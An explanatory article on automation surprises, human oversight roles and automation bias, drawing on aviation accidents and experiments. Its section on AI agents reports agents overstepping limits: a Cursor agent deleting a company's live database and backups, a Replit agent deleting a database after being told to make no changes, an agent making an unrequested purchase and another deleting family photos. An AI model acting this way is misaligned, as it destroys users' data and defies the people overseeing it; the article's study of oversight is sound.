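# Automation surprises and the people who check, carry out and back up what AI recommends

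## What is automation, and which jobs does it leave to people?

Automation is the use of a machine to do all or part of something that a person did or could do. An autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude, a control computer keeps a chemical reactor at its set temperature, and an automatic gearbox changes gear. A person usually remains involved. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment fit together, call this person the operator. The operator may be a pilot, a plant controller, a doctor who reads an AI system's diagnosis or a developer who works with an AI system that writes code. Since the 1970s, these researchers have tried to work out what the operator's job is once the machine does most of the work, and how well people can do it.

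### What counts as automation

Early definitions were either very broad or tied to one kind of equipment. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, starts with a 1956 definition, "replacement of man by machine or use of machines to control machines". In 1991, Charles Billings defined automation as a process that controls a function or task "without human intervention", and his definition became widely accepted. Taken literally, it excludes the many systems that wait for a person's approval.

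Defining automation by what people used to do avoids this trouble. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it as a device or system independently accomplishing a function "formerly carried out by a human", and credits this definition to Parasuraman and Riley (1997) and the National Research Council. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens widened the definition to include functions that a person could conceivably carry out, and functions that the machine carries out only in part.

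Because of the word "could", the 2000 definition includes tasks that people have never done but could do. No clerk ever read every card payment at a large bank for signs of fraud; software did that from the first day. A person could judge any one of those payments, so the software counts as automation under the 2000 definition but arguably not under the older one. Some automated tasks therefore have no former manual workers who could use their experience to oversee the machine.

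### Supervisory control

Engineers use the term supervisory control when a person sets the goals and a computer does the moment-to-moment work. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, describes it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by itself. It reads the sensors, compares the readings with what the operator asked for, moves a valve or a rudder, and reads the sensors again. In a looser sense, the computer processes data for display and turns the operator's short commands into detailed actions, without immediate feedback to the operator. Sheridan and Hennessy compare such a computer to a knowledgeable staff member who stands between the operator and the process.

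An experimental system at MIT in the late 1970s is a simple example. The operator entered the steps for a robot arm to unscrew a nut and put it in a box, saved the sequence, and could then run it by pressing one button. The operator could take back control of the arm by pulling on the control stick.

In *Automation*, a short statement on the field, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Planning and programming happen before the machine starts. Problems tend to come from monitoring, diagnosing and intervening, which happen while it runs, often at short notice.

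### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of how much a machine does comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of underwater vehicles and robot arms that people control from a distance. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reworded the scale's ten levels in 2000. The table below paraphrases their version as Gawron reproduces it.

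| Level | What the computer does | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among the few and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it or leaves it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its choice after a set time | May veto within that time |
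| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Hears about it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | May never hear |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

The older wording differs at level 1, the lowest level. In the version given by Designing Buildings, a construction-industry wiki, even this level ends with the person turning the task over to the computer to carry out. That makes sense for a robot arm on the seabed, which nobody can move by hand.

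Most of the practical argument is about levels 4, 5 and 6. At level 4, the person has to carry out the action, so agreeing with the machine takes some effort. At level 5, the machine acts once the person approves, which takes only a word or a keystroke. If the operator is away, nothing happens. At level 6, the machine acts unless the person vetoes the action in time, so it goes ahead if the operator is away. How much protection the veto gives depends on how long the person has to use it and whether anyone is watching. The researchers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris kept this distinction in their five-step scale of 1995, which Gawron also describes. Their "consensual" systems act once the human agrees, and their "monitored" systems act unless the human vetoes.

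The ten levels combine deciding and acting. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, a hospital system might collect and analyse a patient's readings by itself, propose a dose, and leave the injection to a nurse.

These schemes are better at describing who does what than at predicting how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher that such models may not describe operators in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail there. One likely reason is that the levels don't reflect how often a task comes up. A request for approval is at level 5 whether it comes up once a week or two hundred times a day.

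### Checking, enacting and backing up

Much of the operator's remaining work falls into three jobs. Checking means judging a machine's recommendation and approving or rejecting it before it takes effect. Enacting means carrying out by hand an action the machine has chosen. Backing up means standing ready to take over when the automation fails or reaches its limits.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to free up space in its customer database. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line. The agent gathers information by reading the sizes and dates of the tables. It analyses this information and finds that customers who have bought nothing for seven years take up most of the space. It then decides to delete their records and writes the command. A person or a machine still has to run the command.

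If the agent displays the command and waits for approval, the person is checking, at level 5. (If the command would run after sixty seconds unless the person stopped it, that would be level 6.) The person has to ask whether seven years is the right cutoff, or whether a customer who has bought nothing since 2019 might still have an open warranty claim. This requires knowing something about the records that the agent did not take into account, or at least thinking to look for it.

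If the agent has no access to the live database, an administrator types in the command it recommends. On the ten-level scale this looks like level 4, because the machine only suggests. But if the administrator types whatever the agent suggests, because the company expects it or the queue is long, the machine has in effect decided and the person only carries out the decision. The scale has no level for this arrangement, because on it the machine gains the power to act before the person loses the final say. The four stages can describe it as full automation of the decision and no automation of the action. The administrator can also introduce an error when typing the command. For example, leaving out the condition that limits the deletion to old records would delete every record.

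If the agent runs the command itself, at level 7 or above, the person serves as the backup. A customer might call a week later about a missing account. Someone must then notice that the problem goes beyond one account, find a copy of the data from before the deletion, and restore the old records without overwriting a week of new ones. At levels 8 and 9, that person may not even know that the agent deleted anything.

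These jobs overlap. Whoever types a command has a chance to check it first. If a system gives people time to veto an action before it goes ahead, a person who is watching can check the action, but someone who is away during that time is left to act as a backup.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic short account of why these jobs are hard. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

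Bainbridge argued that designers see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator from the system. But designers make errors too, and she held that these can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also cannot remove the operator altogether, because someone must still do the tasks they cannot automate. Nobody chose these tasks to suit a person or to fit together, so Bainbridge called them "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designer may have provided little support for doing them. Parasuraman and Riley later made the same complaint about what they called automation "abuse", in which designers and managers automate without due regard for human performance and the operator's role becomes a by-product.

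Bainbridge next asks which tasks automation leaves to the operator. The operator must mainly watch that the automation works and, if it doesn't, take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires skills that fade without use and a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must step in suddenly has no time to do this. Something is probably already wrong with the plant by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

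Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. So the plant needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

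She calls the last step more serious. Management installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet now asks the operator to monitor whether it is doing the job well. The computer works faster, on more variables and with more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge from a distance whether the decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, the operator has no clear basis for accepting or rejecting them, and she concludes that the monitor has "an impossible task".

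Bainbridge did not want less automation, and her paper discusses ways to support the operator. For a person to follow a computer's reasoning, she writes, the computer must decide by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even where this is technically inefficient. She also reports a study in which operators performed worse with computer aid, because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Where the operator only converts the computer's instructions into movements, she argues that the computer might as well control a more reliable device.

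### Which parts can be tested

Part of this argument is close to logic, because if a designer automates what can be automated, the remaining tasks are by definition those that could not be. It is a question of fact whether those tasks are harder for people than the whole task was. Most of the other premises are also factual, including the claims that attention fails after half an hour, that unused skills fade, and that a sudden takeover goes worse than continuous control. Experiments can measure each of these effects and show where a claim is worded too strongly. For example, a study in which people miss more signals as the session goes on shows that they get worse at watching, but it doesn't show that watching is humanly impossible.

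Bainbridge acknowledged having little evidence for the claim about designers' errors, because people who collected such data were reluctant to publish figures that were difficult to interpret. There is some evidence on the tasks left to people. Gawron describes an analysis of Swedish injury records from 1985, limited to accidents that involved a machine's control system. A quarter of them happened while the worker was correcting a deviation, such as freeing stuck material, often in a hurry to keep production going. This is consistent with people being left the awkward tasks, but we cannot tell how dangerous such corrections were without knowing how many hours workers spent on them.

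The "impossible task" is the weakest step in the argument. It assumes that people use the machine because it decides better, but they often use it because it is cheaper. Even a person who decides worse on average may catch some of the machine's mistakes, provided the two make mistakes in different cases. For example, the administrator who happens to know about the warranty claims doesn't need to be better than the agent at managing databases to catch its mistake. How many wrong recommendations people catch has to be measured, and will differ between tasks.

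In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) dispute the designer's assumption that human variability is a defect. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams who had to reconfigure new monitoring equipment before each heart operation because they otherwise couldn't follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The equipment worked because people used it differently from how its designers had imagined. This strengthens Bainbridge's case against removing the operator. It also adds a kind of leftover work that she says less about, the daily adjusting that keeps the automation usable.

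### How the argument has aged

In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Strauch compared Bainbridge's predictions with accidents, several of which he had helped to investigate for the US National Transportation Safety Board. One, on the cruise ship *Crown Princess*, illustrates Bainbridge's warning that an operator who takes over "may set the process into oscillation". The captain and his deputy had given the automatic navigation system a setting that did not suit the sea conditions, then widened its steering limits to silence an alarm, and left the bridge. The second mate, who did not know about these settings, saw the ship turning too sharply and switched to manual steering. This sent the ship into growing swings until it heeled over by 24 degrees, injuring 298 people.

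Another case supports her aside that calling the supervisor does not help if the supervisor is out of practice too. When an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, controllers in Edmonton thought a harmless gap in the flow had caused the alarms, and they restarted the pumps twice. The supervisors they called in agreed with them. More than 17 hours passed before a company employee at the site corrected them.

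Strauch adds ironies of his own, including that automation can hide an operator's weakness as well as cause it. The captain of a commuter aircraft that crashed at Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had twice failed flight examinations, partly because of instrument approaches, and afterwards typically let the autopilot fly them. On the accident flight, the autopilot held the path well, but the pilot had to control the airspeed on that aircraft, and it fell until the aircraft stalled.

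Strauch concludes that the ironies remain unresolved and will stay so as long as nobody can build a system that never fails. His cases show that the mechanisms Bainbridge described are real, but not how common they are, because investigators seldom see the takeovers that went right. Strauch also points out that accidents have become rarer. Around 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States; when he wrote, the most recent fatal accident involving a commercial jet there had been in 2013. He attributes the decline partly to more reliable equipment, along with better training, procedures and oversight. This is consistent with Bainbridge's argument, which concerns what people can do when automation fails. Such failures can become rarer without becoming easier to handle. She expected this, and thought that the most successful systems, where the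 operator rarely has to step in, might need the greatest investment in training.

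## Why does automation surprise the people who supervise it?

Automation can confuse its operators even when it works exactly as its designers intended. For example, an airliner may fly past the point where its pilots expected it to descend, or speed up when they expected it to slow down. In 1997, Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings defined such an event as an automation surprise. Woods and Sarter (1998) restate the definition in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* as the automatic flight system doing, or failing to do, something that surprises the crew. The same can happen with any machine that acts on its own for a while.

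Earl Wiener, who studied computerised cockpits in the 1980s, summed up what he heard there in three questions: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" (quoted in Sarter and Woods, 1993, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*). Woods and Sarter later added others from their own interviews, including "How did I get into this mode?"

Surprise depends on what the operator expected, so it is different from a machine failure. Pilots may not be surprised by a warning light that they understand and have trained for. And when Woods and Sarter showed designers evidence of confusion in the cockpit, the designers often replied that the system had "performed as designed". Surprise is also different from startle, the body's reflex to a sudden bang or jolt. Even a quiet, smoothly flying aircraft can puzzle its crew for minutes.

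### How a surprise builds up

A mode is a machine setting that determines how the machine behaves and what a given input does. An airliner's flight management system, the computer where pilots enter the route, altitudes and speeds, has many modes. Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways of changing altitude with it. In vertical speed mode, for example, the aircraft climbs at the rate the pilot has chosen. If the climb is so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range, the system automatically switches to another mode, which protects the airspeed and lets the rate of climb vary. The rate can then change sharply without either pilot touching anything.

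Researchers first described mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, where a person enters a command that would be right in one mode while the program is in another. These programs only respond to input, so the error starts with a person's action. A flight management system also changes mode by itself when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or comes close to a safety limit, so its operator can make a mode error by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods therefore thought the original idea of mode error was too narrow. They use the term mode awareness for a supervisor's ability to follow what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

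Their account of a crash at Bangalore in 1990 shows how much the effect of an input can depend on its timing. A pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude it was already heading for. Because of that timing, the selection put the aircraft into "open descent", a mode that sets the engines to idle and ignores altitude limits the pilots entered earlier. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

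According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the machine acts without having just received a command, its operators have gaps in their mental model (their idea of how it works), and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. These conditions make each other worse. Pilots who don't expect a mode change have little reason to look at the small label that shows it. If they miss the label, they also miss a chance to learn when such changes happen.

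One pilot's report to Sarter and Woods shows how long the gap can stay hidden. Air traffic control had told the crew to level off at about 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. Nothing seemed wrong until they reached the point where the descent should have begun. The aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before they worked out why. When they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the calculated path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

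The crew in this case noticed the problem from what the aircraft did. Woods and Sarter found that this is usual, even though the relevant data is often somewhere on the displays. Operators therefore tend to discover a misunderstanding only after it has begun to affect the flight, when they have less time to correct it.

### What pilots did not know about their aircraft

Sarter and Woods looked for these misunderstandings in three studies of pilots on the Boeing 737-300. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of the respondents agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots with incidents to describe had more reason to reply, so these percentages may be too high, but the researchers mainly wanted the descriptions. Many concerned vertical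 navigation, in which the computer calculates the path of a climb or descent. Pilots could not picture this path, so they could not tell when the aircraft was about to do something unusual.

The researchers also watched ten crews train for the aircraft. The crews soon learned the standard operations, but in the last sessions many still had trouble explaining how the parts of the system worked together. Some could describe what the automatic throttles did in a normal takeoff but could not apply this knowledge to an aborted one.

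For the third study, Sarter and Woods designed a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around the problems they had collected, and twenty pilots flew it in a training simulator. Fourteen flew the aircraft in airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the twenty had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route.

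The pilots did much worse on unusual events. Before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttles on. Below 64 knots, the system pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to switch it off. Only four pilots included this step at once, and one of them did not know why it was needed. Seven pilots did not know a working way to leave the automatic approach mode if a controller suddenly ordered a turn. Later, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although the signal's indicator had vanished from the display they were looking directly at.

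Sarter and Woods chose these events because pilots had trouble with them, so the results do not measure how often pilots go wrong on an ordinary flight. In the takeoff question, the pilots only described what they would do. With their hands on real throttles, some might have felt the levers move and held them back. But the study is good evidence that people can use a complex machine competently for a thousand hours without knowing how it behaves in an emergency. Some had not realised this, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." If that is common, questionnaires will underestimate the problem, because pilots cannot report gaps they are unaware of.

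### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine people, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the crash to a combination of circumstances that began with a false altitude reading.

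The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The left one supplied the captain's display and the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust. The right one supplied the first officer's display and the autopilot in use. The first officer was flying under the captain's supervision, and a third pilot sat behind them as an observer.

During the approach, the left altimeter read minus 8 feet. It did not register this as an error, so the autothrottle kept using it instead of switching to the right-hand altimeter. The crew had some evidence of the fault. The captain's display showed the false height, and a landing gear warning sounded several times while the aircraft was still thousands of feet up. The captain said "radio altimeter" after one warning, and the observer later said that the altimeter had failed. But the pilots did not know that the autothrottle depended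 on this altimeter. The Board concluded that they could not have known, because neither their manuals nor their training explained how such a fault would affect other systems.

Air traffic control had kept the aircraft at 2,000 feet, so it had to join the glide path, the sloping line down to the runway, from above. When the crew selected a descent to reach it, the autothrottle changed to "retard flare", a mode that closes the throttles just before touchdown and normally starts below 27 feet. It started at almost 2,000 feet because an altimeter read minus 8 feet and the flaps were extended for landing. The word "RETARD" appeared on both pilots' displays, and the thrust levers moved to idle.

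An aircraft that has to lose both height and speed needs little thrust, so the levers looked normal at idle. The mistake began to matter when the aircraft reached the glide path at about 1,300 feet. It soon needed more thrust, but the autothrottle supplied none. The autopilot, which had the correct height, kept the aircraft on the path by raising the nose, which slowed it further.

At about 750 feet, the speed fell below the 144 knots the crew had selected. At 126 knots, the frame around the airspeed reading changed colour and began to flash. The pilots were still working through the landing checklist, though their airline's rules required them to finish it by 1,000 feet or break off the landing. None of them reacted to the falling speed until the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column when the aircraft is close to stalling, went off at 460 feet. That was 24 seconds after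 the speed dropped below the selected value and more than a minute after "RETARD" appeared, and their attempt to recover came too late.

All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions were present. The autothrottle changed mode without a command, the crew did not know that an altimeter fault could cause this, and the main sign of the change was one word on a busy display. Yet the accident also involved a faulty altimeter and a lapse in basic monitoring, since a pilot can see that the airspeed is too low without understanding the autothrottle.

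Boeing had known about the problem. In 2004, its safety review board discussed two flights on which the same mode had started at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, the board concluded that pilots had enough warnings to step in. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) notes that every other crew with a similar altimeter problem had coped with it. Boeing's reasoning therefore fitted nearly all the cases, but it relied on somebody watching the airspeed every time. Boeing's data were also incomplete, because most crews never reported the problem.

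### How common surprises are

Accident reports don't show how often surprises end harmlessly, so de Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots. They estimated that a pilot has about three surprises a year, but one serious enough to report only every one to three years. Fewer than 10% of the surprises that pilots described put the aircraft into an undesired state. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight modes, and during duty periods of more than eight hours.

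The typical pilot in the survey flew 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is very roughly one per hundred flights. Many of the surprises were minor. One pilot described entering a new approach into the computer while already on the approach, and seeing the aircraft turn back towards the starting point. The pilot wrote that the reason was clear, but that it was still a surprise for a fraction of a second.

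These figures come from volunteers' memories. People forget small surprises, which would make the estimate too low, but those who remember several may be more willing to answer the questionnaire, which would make it too high. Either way, the survey suggests that crews correct nearly all surprises before they do harm. According to Woods and Sarter, this is because pilots learn to work around the awkward parts of the system, and because a misunderstanding usually becomes dangerous only when combined with other problems, such as fatigue or an unusual flight situation.

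### Inattention or misunderstanding?

The Dutch survey also tested two explanations of why surprises happen. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) takes one of them from Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who emphasise complacency, meaning that people monitor a machine less closely than its reliability warrants. On this account, a long run without problems leads operators to trust the automation too much and stop checking it properly.

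The rival explanation, sense-making, is that people interpret what they see in light of their expectations and revise that interpretation when the mismatch grows too large to ignore. On this view, surprise is a normal result of working with a complicated machine whose behaviour is hard to follow. De Boer and Dekker treat the pilots, displays and computers as one system that has to keep track of the flight together, so they usually see a surprise as a breakdown in coordination rather than one person's lapse.

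They derived different predictions from the two explanations and compared them with pilots' answers about their most recent surprise.

| Question | Complacency predicts | Sense-making predicts | What pilots answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did your trust in the system fall? | Often, and considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change; 9% reported a marked fall |
| How did you discover the surprise? | Through an alarm or a colleague | By yourself | 89% by themselves; 7% through an alarm; 5% through the other pilot |
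| What caused it? (several answers allowed) | Too much trust, poor awareness of the situation | Poor knowledge of the system | Malfunction 63%; wrong input 24%; too much trust 21%; lack of knowledge 19%; poor awareness 14% |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that the answers fit the sense-making explanation on all three questions. The evidence is weaker than that suggests. The most common cause, "system malfunction", supports neither explanation as it stands. De Boer and Dekker count it as a lack of understanding, because certified aircraft systems rarely malfunction. They may be right, but this substitutes their diagnosis for the pilots' own. Without it, lack of knowledge, at 19%, is no more common than too much trust, which pilots named in 38 of the 180 surprises, or 21%. (The paper gives 12% for too much trust, but that is its share of all 315 answers.)

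Answers to the question about discovery leave out every lapse that nobody noticed, because pilots can only describe surprises they know about. A pilot who points out a problem to another may also remember it as a surprise that he or she discovered alone. The pilots had a median of 7,500 flying hours and had probably been surprised many times before, so one more surprise might not change their trust in the automation, even if they had been watching it carelessly.

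De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that self-reports are unreliable and that volunteers may differ from other pilots. People are bad at reporting their own inattention and, as the simulator study found, the gaps in their own knowledge. A survey can therefore record how pilots explain their surprises, but not where they were looking beforehand. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to record pilots' eye movements before a surprise and test what they know about the system.

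The two explanations may also be less opposed than they appear in this debate. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, still calls them "fundamentally divergent", but flight 1951 fits both. The crew could not have known how the altimeter affected the autothrottle, and they also failed to watch the airspeed. Their misunderstanding may have contributed to their inattention, since idle thrust had been what they expected a minute earlier.

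### Surprises from AI agents

AI agents have few fixed modes for a person to lose track of. They take instructions in ordinary language and choose their own steps. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) see mode error and automation surprise as forerunners of the failures that now occur with agents, but they note that the older research was about trained operators of machines with fixed functions. Most people who use agents are untrained, and the tasks they hand over are open-ended.

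Wang and colleagues collected 695 publicly documented incidents with AI systems, from chatbots to coding agents, and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. They classed 453 incidents as low autonomy, where a person took part in each step, and 242 as high autonomy, where the system worked by itself between points of human involvement. All 12 kinds occurred at both levels. In the largest group, with 261 incidents, the system went beyond what the user thought they had asked for.

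One of their high-autonomy cases closely resembles a cockpit surprise. In 2026, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor was doing a routine task for the company PocketOS on a test version of its software. The agent used an access token, a digital key, that someone had issued for managing internet domains. The token also let it delete live data, though nothing made this obvious. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it.

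Woods and Sarter's three conditions apply to this case. The agent made the deletion on its own during a task about something else. The people responsible apparently did not know what the token allowed. Nine seconds was also too short for them to act on any feedback they got.

The token also worked much like a mode, because it determined what the agent's actions could do and was largely invisible to the user. Wang and colleagues argue more broadly that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on its setup. Permissions, approval rules and access to live systems all affect what an instruction can lead to, and the user may not know how they are set.

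AI agents can surprise people by how they interpret a request, a problem with no close equivalent in the cockpit. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 and charged them to his card. An airline can, at least in principle, teach its pilots every mode of a flight management system, but nobody can list every way an agent might interpret a request. This also makes surprises harder to distinguish from malfunctions. Engineers can check an autothrottle against its specification, but they can't tell from a request to find eggs whether buying them would be an error.

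For the same reason, a supervisor can't be sure that an agent will obey a prohibition. In July 2025, a company founder told a coding agent from the software firm Replit to make no changes, and it deleted the company's live database anyway. The open descent mode at Bangalore also ignored limits that pilots had entered, but a manual can state exactly when it does so. An instruction typed to an agent is one of many things that influence what it does next, and there is no comparable rule for when the agent will follow it.

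Agents could in principle give much better feedback than a one-word label on a display, because a user can ask them Wiener's questions directly. The Replit agent reported that it had deleted the database without permission, but the founder learned of this only after the deletion was complete. An agent's explanation of its own action may also not match what produced it. An agent's effects can also be harder to see than those of a flight computer. Pilots usually notice a surprise because the aircraft does something odd. When a user asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to tidy a desktop, nothing showed which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

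Delay is a particular problem when agents work alone. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which a failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it, and 54 of them were at high autonomy. This fits the idea that longer stretches of unsupervised work leave people less time to react. The comparison with lower autonomy is rough, because most of the high-autonomy incidents are also more recent and involve more capable systems. The collection also depends on what people chose to make public and does not count the tasks that went well, so it cannot give a rate for agents to compare with the Dutch pilots' three surprises a year.

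## How often do people catch a wrong recommendation?

A company that makes its AI agent ask before acting hopes to prevent surprises like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. The protection this approval step gives depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that people reject. Ordinary records rarely show this rate because nobody has marked which recommendations were wrong. Researchers therefore plant errors in a simulated task and count how many the person misses.

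### Complacency and automation bias

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It is different from complacency, the lax monitoring mentioned above as one explanation of automation surprises.

Suppose a bank's software recommends which card payments to block, and an analyst oversees it. After months without complaints, the analyst becomes complacent and stops sampling the payments that the software lets through, although it still misses a few frauds every week. Later, the software recommends blocking a payment to a hospital, and the analyst blocks it without opening the customer's history, which shows the same payment every month. This is automation bias, because the analyst relied on the recommendation instead of checking the evidence.

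Researchers also sort the resulting errors by what the machine did. In an omission error, a person misses a problem, such as a fraud the analyst no longer looks for, because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as the analyst did with the hospital payment.

Complacency and automation bias overlap in practice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that both depend largely on where people direct their attention. Automation bias can lead to omission and commission errors. Experts and beginners are prone to both complacency and automation bias.

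Complacency is hard to prove because someone has to decide how much monitoring a machine warrants. If a bank's software missed one fraud in ten million payments, an analyst who rarely checked the payments might be using their time well. A single missed failure is therefore weak evidence of complacency. Researchers need to compare people who monitor the same kind of machine under different conditions.

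### Experiments in simulated cockpits

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) compared how well people noticed automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant and when it varied. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a PC. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For the others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

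When monitoring was their only task, however, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This qualifies Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display. In these fairly short sessions, people began to miss failures when they also had to attend to the steering and the fuel. Most real operators also have other tasks, since few employers pay someone only to watch.

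In an experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people with an automated aid miss things they would have noticed without one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map never were.

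Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, or 65%, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

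Even so, the aid improved their overall score. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without. The averages show where the difference came from:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 on which the aid was wrong or silent | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

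The aid helped the students respond correctly to about eleven more events but led them to get about six others wrong. Acting alone, the aid would have been right on 88 events, and the students using it did better by less than one event. They corrected nearly six of its mistakes but went wrong on about five events that it had handled correctly.

Too much faith in the aid does not explain this well, because the students underestimated it. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of the events, but it actually announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. However, they reported this feeling after the flights, so some may have adopted this view to explain their own behaviour.

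In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs made as many errors as people who worked alone, though the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, which left them less attention for checking. Telling the students that they must verify every instruction did not help, and neither did printing the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 out of six, against 3.84 after ordinary training), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

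The participants were students working for course credit, and no real aircraft depended on them. But the check was also very easy, since it took only one glance at an instrument they knew to be accurate.

### Pilots who had to give consent

Professionals with a real stake in the task might check more carefully. Under management by consent, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale, a system acts only once the operator agrees. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested this arrangement with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, and each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have stopped.

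Olson and Sarter (1999) define two kinds of conflict in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong for the flight, as with an order to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is sound but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot does not expect.

The pilots often failed to notice the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at noticing implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they had expected.

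*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) suggests that pilots of computerised aircraft miss errors because they no longer scan all their instruments in turn. They look at particular indications to confirm that the machine is doing what they asked. In some flight computers, for example, changing the landing runway also deletes the altitude limits for the descent. A pilot who checks for the new runway will find it and have no reason to look for the missing limits. AI agents create the same difficulty when they do more than the user asked. A user who asked an agent to tidy a folder will probably check that the folder is tidy, and may not notice if the agent also changed something else.

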